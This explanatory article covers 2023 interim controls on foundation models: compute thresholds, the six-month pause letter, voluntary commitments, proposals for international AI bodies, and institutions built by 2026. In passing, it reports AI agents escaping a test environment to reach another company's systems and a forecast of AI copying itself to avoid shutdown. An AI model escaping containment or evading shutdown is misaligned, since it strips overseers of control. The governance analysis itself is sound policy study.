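# Interim controls on foundation models in 2023, before global institutions existed

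## What was growing in 2023, and what an interim measure is

Interim controls on foundation models are the steps that governments and AI companies took or proposed in 2023 to limit the risks of the largest AI models, when no international body had a mandate over those models. They ranged from an open letter asking laboratories to stop training for six months to a data-protection authority's order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Several of them depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, which was growing very fast.

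### Models, training runs and weights

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in August 2021, partly because "large language model" was too narrow for a method that also works on images. Still, most people argued about language models in 2023, and the systems behind ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Bard (Google) were all language models.

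The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit it hosted in November 2023, describes how developers make a foundation model. In pre-training, they feed the model millions or billions of text documents and have it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), adjusting its internal numbers after each error. They then fine-tune it on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. The single large computation that produces the model is called the training run, and pre-training uses the vast majority of the computing.

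At the end of training, the developer has a very long list of learned numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model, or fine-tune it for a tiny fraction of what pre-training cost. A control on training can therefore target one expensive event, the pre-training run. After that, control depends on who has a copy of the weights.

A frontier model is a foundation model that matches or exceeds the most capable so far and might have capabilities dangerous to public safety. This definition combines two from 2023 that differ slightly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous, for example by evading human control or letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. The British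 definition is based on relative capability and covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

Neither a model's rank nor its danger is easy to write into a rule. Anyone can look up roughly how a model ranks, but the ranking shifts with each release. The rule is meant to address danger, but nobody in 2023 could reliably tell before training whether a model would be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use as it stood. As a first way of picking out candidates, they suggested looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computation. They acknowledged that this was a proxy, since good data and new algorithms also produce leading models.

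### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. People often confuse this total with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine performs each second, which is like confusing distance with speed.

For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

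training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, adding 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate, omitting a term that depends on the length of the text because it is small for the models in question.

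OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 operations because it uses the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

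The formula needs two numbers that developers don't always publish. Without them, an estimator can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice (typically 30 to 50% in large runs). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, used this method to estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 67 times the figure for GPT-3.

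Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, says that the estimate of GPT-4's training compute rests on second-hand reporting about the hardware and the training time. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest confidence grade, "speculative", for which the 90% interval extends by a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that runs from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, little more than twice GPT-3, to about 6.5 × 10^26. The true figure is probably much nearer the middle, and Epoch's separate list of very large models puts the same estimate one grade higher. Still, this is what specialists could establish about the world's best-known model without the developer's help, and a regulator with no power to demand figures would have been in much the same position.

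### How fast, and how few

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the late-2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That means a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

In an earlier analysis, with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of four- to fivefold a year and checked the figure by projecting forward from GPT-3. At fourfold growth, the largest model by March 2023 would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at fivefold, 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. For December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, the projections are 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and the estimate for that model is 5 × 10^25. The check is weaker than it looks because the growth rates came from data that included these models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have had a range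 of three- to sevenfold. So nobody in 2020 could have been very sure of the pace, though even threefold growth a year is fast compared with how quickly legislation is made.

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it is 25 times bigger after two years and 125 times bigger after three. A law or treaty that took three years to agree would therefore apply to much larger models than its drafters had in mind. Algorithms were also improving, and the UK government cited research suggesting that this roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. So any threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes outdated, because more models exceed it and the models below it become more capable.

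Very few firms could pay for runs of this size in 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. This amortised figure covers electricity and the share of the chips' useful life that the run used up. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. According to the paper, individual estimates of this kind are accurate only to within a factor of three or four. The $40 million also excludes staff costs, which, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost of the four models for which the paper calculated them.

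Developers without $800 million to buy chips could rent them instead. Cost estimates based on public cloud prices were, on average, about twice the amortised estimates, but still far below the purchase price. However, a developer who rents depends on a cloud provider, which knows roughly how many chips the developer is using.

The amortised cost of frontier training runs had been rising 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) the UK government expected that only "the few companies with access to the requisite resources" would build such models in the short term. The 2023 models that Epoch AI lists at or above 10^25 FLOP came from just three companies: OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection AI. A government could easily have met with all of them together. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models from twelve developers in the United States, China, France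 and Saudi Arabia. The number of developers grew despite rising costs because the money available also grew.

Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into one capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature had been gaining 6 points a year, so by late 2026 the best models had made about five years' progress at the older rate in a little over two years. Interim controls had to cover these models as well as the chatbots of 2023.

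### The year in order

The measures came within nine months of one another.

- **22 March.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **30 March.** Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.
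- **16 May.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that powerful models should need a licence, which is government permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model.
- **10 July.** Chinese regulators issued interim measures for generative AI services, in force from 15 August.
- **21 July.** Seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, public promises with no legal penalty of their own.
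- **19 September.** Anthropic published a policy built on if-then commitments: promises to take a stated safety step, including stopping, if a test shows a stated capability.
- **17 October.** The US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips.
- **30 October.** President Biden signed an executive order with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The duty was to report, and the main threshold was 10^26 operations.
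- **1 and 2 November.** The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) describes as a meeting of AI companies, governments and civil society.
- **8 December.** Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached political agreement on the AI Act.

By Epoch's estimates, the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the first and last of these dates.

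### What makes a measure interim, and whether anyone can enforce it

An interim measure is a control that a government or company can adopt quickly and that is meant to serve until a more permanent law or institution replaces it. In 2023, the replacement many people had in mind was a global institution, a standing international body with a mandate over advanced AI. Governments and companies could usually act quickly because they used powers they already had. Italy's authority applied a data-protection law that had been in force for years, and companies could publish promises without a vote. The AI Act is an exception because it is permanent legislation, but most of its duties applied only years after the agreement, so interim measures were needed until then.

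Whether a measure can be enforced depends on whom it covers, how anyone would detect a breach, what penalty follows, and who can withdraw the measure.

A promise covers only the companies that make it, and a compute threshold covers only developers who train above it. Coverage looked easy when three companies accounted for the largest models, but a firm that fine-tunes another developer's released weights may end up with a very capable model while using too little compute to reach any threshold.

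Detection is harder because outsiders can only roughly estimate how many operations a developer used, as with GPT-4. Officials need reports from the developer or from its suppliers, such as chip sellers and cloud providers, or else the right to inspect. Anderljung and colleagues included registration and reporting among their three "building blocks" of regulation and also suggested protecting whistleblowers. Without such measures, officials will not know whether companies are obeying a rule, however strict it is.

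The same white paper calls self-regulation an important first step but says it is unlikely to be enough. Its stronger options are licensing and a supervisory authority that can sanction companies. A fine comes after a company has broken the rules, and a company with $800 million of hardware may decide that a small one is worth paying. Refusing a licence stops a model before anyone trains or releases it, but the government then has to judge a model that may not exist yet.

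None of the three building blocks (safety standards, visibility for regulators, and compliance) addresses how a measure can be withdrawn. That omission is reasonable in a proposal for lasting regulation, but it matters a great deal for an interim measure, because whatever made the measure quick to adopt often makes it quick to drop. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office, but repealing a statute takes another vote of the legislature.

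## The argument that near-term controls had to come first

Company promises and executive orders are easy to drop, so the case for relying on them depends on what else was available. In 2023 the alternative was global institutions that existed only as proposals. Several groups worked on designs for them between May and October, and some of the same people argued that certain controls were needed before any such institution was ready.

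### The institutions on paper

On 22 May, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, for AI far beyond human level. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The co-founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable.

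They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold. They also wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

In July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated the jobs that such a body might do. Their group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they described four models:

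| Model | Job | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research base; politicisation |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Keeping standards current; persuading states to join |
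| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | The same systems can do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers compute and models for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from the leading companies |

Only the Governance Organization resembles the agency OpenAI proposed, and Ho and colleagues were cautious about it. They thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult".

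A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed inspecting states instead of firms to avoid that difficulty. Member states would agree on minimum standards, and each state's own regulator would apply them to its companies. An International AI Organization would then check whether states were applying the standards and certify those that were. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

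If certification requires a state to have these trade bans in its own law, enforcement becomes the default. States would have to act together to exempt a violator, whereas they normally have to act together to punish one and often don't. The IAEA, by comparison, can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues also expected states with leading laboratories to prefer their scheme because no international inspector would need to see a company's secrets.

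The fourth effort was at the United Nations, where Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The body could recommend institutions but had no authority over any developer.

### Four premises

The argument for near-term controls is scattered across these papers and others from the same months. Put together, it has four premises:

1. AI capability grows faster than international institutions form.
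2. Some of the possible harms cannot be undone.
3. Governments can reach the few firms and chip suppliers that matter without a treaty.
4. Early controls do not block better ones later.

If all four hold, governments and companies should put controls into force at home before a global institution is ready. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the early controls reduce risk, which promises do only if they are kept.

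The IAEA's own history illustrates the gap in speed. President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957, about 3.6 years later. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. At the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, that gives:

4^3.6 ≈ 150 and 5^3.6 ≈ 330

If an agency had taken as long to open as the IAEA did, training runs would have reached between 3 × 10^27 and 7 × 10^27 FLOP by then, projecting from the estimate for GPT-4. Capability rises much more slowly than compute, so the resulting models would not have been 150 or 330 times as capable as GPT-4.

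The comparison is only one case, and the length of the delay depends on the dates chosen. The United States had already proposed an Atomic Development Authority in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA was founded. Ending the count at the founding also understates the delay. Inspections covering all of a country's nuclear material became common only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, so the agency existed for more than a decade before it had the role people usually have in mind when they propose an IAEA for AI.

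The clearest example of irreversible harm is the loss of model weights. Once a developer has published them, or a thief has copied them, nobody can collect every copy, so a rule that comes a year late has no effect on those models. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper by 24 researchers including Bengio and Hinton, made a much larger claim. It warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could copy themselves across servers to avoid being shut down.

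The point about weights is a fact about digital files, whereas loss of control was a forecast. That forecast was partly tested in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not an irreversible loss of control, but according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a UN scientific panel called it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control.

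Many other harms from AI are easier to remedy. A court can order compensation for a false accusation by a chatbot, and an employer can stop using a biased hiring tool. So irreversibility is a good reason for early controls on security and the release of weights, but a weaker reason for other early controls.

In 2023, at least one government could reach the right companies without a treaty. OpenAI, Google and Inflection, the three developers at the top of Epoch AI's list, were all American. Trager and colleagues noted that the supply chains for AI chips were also highly concentrated. A single government can also act quickly. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days.

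A government can act this quickly only if the company is within its borders. Most countries have no such company. Most also lack the expertise to assess the newest models, a UN panel found in a report that The Standard summarised in *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Without a treaty, these countries have to rely on Washington or Beijing.

The number of firms that controls must reach also grows with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Over the 3.6 years that the IAEA took to set up, the cost would fall 63-fold, so a model at GPT-4's level that cost $40 million to train in 2023 would cost a little over $600,000. This rough extrapolation is awkward for both sides, because a government can keep track of the most advanced developers while thousands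 of other organisations become able to afford the capability that worried people in 2023. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy said an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is difficult to control.

That makes 2023 look like an unusually good moment to act. It also means controls on a few firms gain only a limited amount of time.

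### Buying time, building steps and acting under uncertainty

Supporters of putting near-term controls first disagreed about what the controls were for, which matters for judging whether the controls succeeded.

Some people wanted to buy time with the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 proposed. At four- to fivefold annual growth, the largest training run grows by a factor of 2 to 2.2 in six months, so a pause that every developer observed would have delayed roughly that much growth. Six months is about a seventh of the time it took to set up the IAEA. Trager and colleagues allowed six months after a global summit for agreement on the structure of their proposed organisation, but not on its standards. A pause could therefore have covered the opening negotiation at best, and only if governments had started negotiating when it began. Otherwise, developers would have resumed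 training with more chips and no new rules.

OpenAI envisioned that companies would first voluntarily adopt elements of what an international agency might one day require. Individual countries would then turn these into law, and the agency would come last. A practical advantage of this order is that a company that has already been audited can tell legislators what an auditor needs to see. The White House commitments of July 2023 were consistent with this sequence, since the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

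However, the companies choose which elements to adopt, and they have every reason to begin with the least demanding ones. If the next step never comes, the voluntary step is the only control in place, so a staged approach can fail even when every company keeps its commitments.

A third group argued for acting despite not knowing enough. Anderljung and colleagues ended their white paper on frontier regulation by setting out the uncertainties in their proposal and urging governments to start taking practical steps anyway. Bengio and colleagues made a similar case more urgently. They wrote that companies had the cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that while the world had taken decades to confront climate change, for AI "decades could be too long".

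They asked for five immediate measures: registration of models, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, monitoring of supercomputer use, and access for regulators to test advanced systems before release. For exceptionally capable future models, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, pause it, and require security that could withstand another state's hackers. Until regulations were in place, the major companies should publish if-then commitments detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinise.

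This version does not depend on any later institution. It is a bet about costs, which one can write as an inequality. Let p be the probability of a serious, irreversible harm before better institutions exist, H the size of that harm, r the share of the risk that an early control removes, and C everything the control costs, including any damage to later policy. Early action is worthwhile if:

r × p × H > C

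Most of the disputes of 2023 were about one of these four quantities. People who thought catastrophe was far-fetched put p near zero. Those who thought company promises were empty put r near zero, which kept the left side close to zero even if H was large.

The UN's scientific panel described the same dilemma in July 2026. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This gives the argument some support, but the support isn't independent, because Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel.

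### Objections and replies

**Rules written too early may become hard to change.** A rule written for chatbots may suit autonomous agents badly, and by the time agents are in use, companies will have built their procedures around it. Ho and colleagues worried that standards would struggle to keep pace with the technology. Bengio and colleagues in effect replied that governments should avoid fixing details in law and should give expert national bodies the authority to act swiftly. That would make rules easy to change, but also easy to drop. Still, this objection is a poor reason to wait for a global institution, since a treaty is usually harder to amend than a regulation.

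**Incumbents may capture the rules.** OpenAI itself proposed the agency that would inspect it. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the July paper, and employees of Microsoft helped write the August one. The standard reply is that a high threshold leaves small firms alone, and both OpenAI and Bengio and colleagues wanted to spare small models the burden. A high threshold protects a university laboratory, but not a challenger that must cross it to overtake the incumbents. It also leaves open who writes the standards. Trager and colleagues addressed this by proposing a board that would include civil society and states that have no frontier developers. OpenAI's post made only a general call for public oversight.

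**Weak measures may take the place of binding ones.** A legislature that has just watched companies sign promises may conclude that the problem is under control. Defenders of the ladder instead expect promises to show legislators what to require. By July 2026 there were more than 40 governance frameworks and guidelines around the world. The UN panel found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested, as WAM reported in *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Soft measures had therefore accumulated without becoming a single binding system. It is much harder to say whether they prevented one, because the countries that declined to go further might have done nothing at all without them.

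**Restraint at home may help rivals abroad.** Ho and colleagues observed that people were already using national competitiveness as an argument against regulation. The objection is strong against a pause, because a country that pauses loses some of its lead, but it is weak against other controls. Protecting weights from theft keeps them away from rivals, and an incident report takes a developer very little time. Trager and colleagues answered the objection differently, by proposing to make market access conditional on compliance, so that countries with lax controls would be the ones at a disadvantage.

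The objection still has as much political force as before. When Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

One objection is that present harms deserve priority, because discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people in 2023, while loss of control was hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues answered that this was "not a question of either/or", since the two kinds of risk often have similar mechanisms and solutions. They were right about some measures, such as a duty to report incidents, which can cover a discriminatory system as well as a dangerous one. But legislators have limited time, and rules that apply only above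 a compute threshold don't cover a small model that screens job applicants. OpenAI also can't give this reply, because its post described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies and proposed that the new agency ignore them.

Governments can build international institutions while they introduce national controls. Trager and colleagues recommended encouraging national regulation and setting up the international regime at the same time, perhaps starting with a small group of states and adding others later. None of the four premises counts against this. They still support the claim that national controls would begin to bind developers sooner, even if work on both started on the same day. Anyone who took "first" to mean that diplomats could wait had drawn the wrong conclusion, and a damaging one if institutions really are slow to build.

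### What states had built by December 2026

The record is now long enough to check the premise about delay. The table shows how long each body took and how much training compute grew over that time, at rates of fourfold and fivefold a year.

| Body | Start | In operation or signed | Years | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 | 150 to 330 times (had AI been growing then) |
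| UN scientific panel | October 2023 | March 2026 | 2.4 | 28 to 48 times |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | October 2023 | July 2026 | 2.7 | 42 to 77 times |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | 1.0 | 4 to 5 times |
| OpenAI's proposed agency | May 2023 | Does not exist | 3.5 so far | 130 to 280 times |

The start date given for both UN bodies is that of the advisory body that preceded them. That body recommended creating the panel, as Guterres recalled at the panel's first meeting (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 members on three-year terms. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. A fuller report should follow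 in 2027.

The UN's AI panel closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had described three years earlier, including the difficulty they predicted. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warned that the panel could lose authority if it failed to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Its role is scientific and not regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* points out, so it can tell governments that a model is dangerous but cannot stop anyone from training it.

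The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the best evidence against the premise, because it shows that states can found an intergovernmental organisation for AI in a year. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). By late 2026 it had held its first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

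They did it by leaving out the parts that are hard to agree on. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes aims such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but no power to inspect or penalise a developer. Besides China, the members it names are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, none of which had a developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models. WAICO shows that a willing group can sign an agreement like this quickly, but it is little help in estimating how long it would take to get the United States and China to accept the same inspector.

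The US and Chinese governments have got as far as talking. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a communication channel for incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese statement calls the same arrangement an AI dialogue. Both statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no opening date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

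Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. This is a small-scale version of OpenAI's ladder and probably the best concrete example of why a national measure may have to precede an international one, since a government without a domestic reporting requirement may have nothing to share.

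Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trager and colleagues had expected military agreements to come more slowly than civilian ones. On this narrow point the military agreement came first, perhaps because a statement of principle about weapons needs no inspectors. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship allowed, VOA reported.

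By December 2026, almost as much time had passed since OpenAI's post as between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's statute, and no global body could inspect a training run or certify a country. The premise about delay holds for institutions with those powers. WAICO took a year, so drafting and signing evidently do not explain the delay. The reason seems to be that the two leading countries are unwilling to submit to inspection, and keeping an interim control in place longer does not by itself change that. This is a serious problem for the people who wanted to buy time or build a ladder, because both plans depend on such an institution eventually existing. It matters less to those who wanted to act under uncertainty, who could defend an early control by what it prevented in the meantime.

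Calls for stronger controls became more frequent in the last months of 2026. In September, a candidate to lead the UN revived the proposal to regulate AI like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 1 December, several EU ministers called for closer international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary's technology minister proposed that the EU initiate a global agreement (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027.

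Guterres has set the only deadline. On 23 November he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). If they meet that deadline, the framework will arrive four and a half years after OpenAI's post. At the same growth rates, the largest training run will have grown between 500 and 1,400 times over that period.

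## Pauses: the six-month letter and the companies' conditional promises

The most direct way to give governments time was to stop training larger models until there were rules for them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on every developer to stop immediately for at least six months. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI made narrower promises. Each said it would stop on its own if tests showed that a model was becoming too dangerous for the safeguards in place.

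### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for the halt to cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange the halt quickly.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on making existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret would continue. The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and said that this point had arrived.

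By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but no executives of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, who could have ordered a halt.

Three weeks later the institute followed up with recommendations for governments, which it meant to be useful whether or not anyone paused. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) has seven:

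- mandatory audits by third parties, with certification before release
- a risk assessment as a condition of access to large amounts of compute
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm, which for developers of general-purpose systems would not depend on proof of negligence
- watermarks in model weights, so that a developer could trace a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023
- more public money for safety research
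- standards for labelling AI-generated content

The institute admitted that governments might not manage all this in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations. It also described the pause as lasting until laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove that a large language model was that safe, so a pause that depended on such proof could have lasted for years instead of six months.

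### Why nobody could enforce it

No laboratory is known to have paused in response. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest version used more compute than GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have been doing what the signatories wanted in a narrow sense, but it had not agreed to anything and outsiders had no way to check.

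As the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which includes his statement, also lists US congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law as progress since March. The letter may have helped to bring these about, but ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas, so the timing doesn't show how much the letter contributed.

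The signatories never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". If they meant training compute, only OpenAI knew the threshold, because it had not published the figure. If they meant ability, a developer would have to train a model to find out whether it exceeded the threshold.

A limit set at GPT-4 would also have affected competitors very unequally. In its April brief, the institute cited an estimate that GPT-4 had used about 700% more compute than the next-largest model, Google's Minerva. On that estimate, Google could have made its training runs eight times larger before reaching the limit, while OpenAI would have had to stop immediately. A limit at each company's own best model would have avoided this but preserved OpenAI's lead for six months, so either limit would have given some company a commercial reason to object.

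No one could have verified a halt either, although the signatories had asked for a verifiable one. A data centre training a model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The institute recommended that governments monitor data centres and that chips carry firmware to alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs, but neither system existed when the letter came out.

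Companies that can't check on each other need a lot of trust. Suppose each developer would keep to a pause with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n developers keep to it is then q^n. If q is 0.9, the chance is 73% for the three companies that led in 2023 and 28% for the twelve that had trained models of that size by mid-2025:

0.9^3 ≈ 0.73 and 0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

In practice, the companies' decisions wouldn't be independent, since one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow. That makes the prospect worse, unless a public promise also makes each company more reluctant to defect first.

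Even a pause that every company wanted would have raised an antitrust problem. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and good intentions don't necessarily excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that public safety justified a ban on competitive bidding among engineers. European law also covers agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which was bad for public health, an AI pause might be good for it, but a company's lawyers would still have hesitated to approve one. A government-ordered moratorium would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making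 an agreement with their rivals.

### A pause with a trigger

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tried to fix several of these faults in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). They proposed replacing the fixed date with a test result. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and any whose model failed would pause certain research and development. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work. They would then analyse the capability, take precautions and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

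This scheme costs developers little until somebody finds something dangerous, and it has a defined end. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, from the least to the most binding. Each has its own weakness:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A developer can refuse, or keep quiet about a failed test |
| Pausing agreement | Developers have promised one another in advance | Competitors are openly agreeing to restrict their work |
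| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every participant's models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | The auditor needs deep access, and regulators may still see a pact between competitors |
| Legal duty | The law requires tests, and a pause after a dangerous result | Legislatures act slowly, and each covers only its own territory |

Alaga and Schuett concluded that coordinated pausing was promising but that developers would need to overcome practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law. The versions that a company could adopt soonest were also the easiest to ignore. The companies' actual commitments were weaker than any of the four versions in one respect, because each company promised to pause its own work after its own tests, and none promised to stop if a rival's model failed.

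### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic acknowledges in *UK AI Safety Summit* that the idea of such a policy came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) limited its promises to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. It borrowed the policy's structure from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

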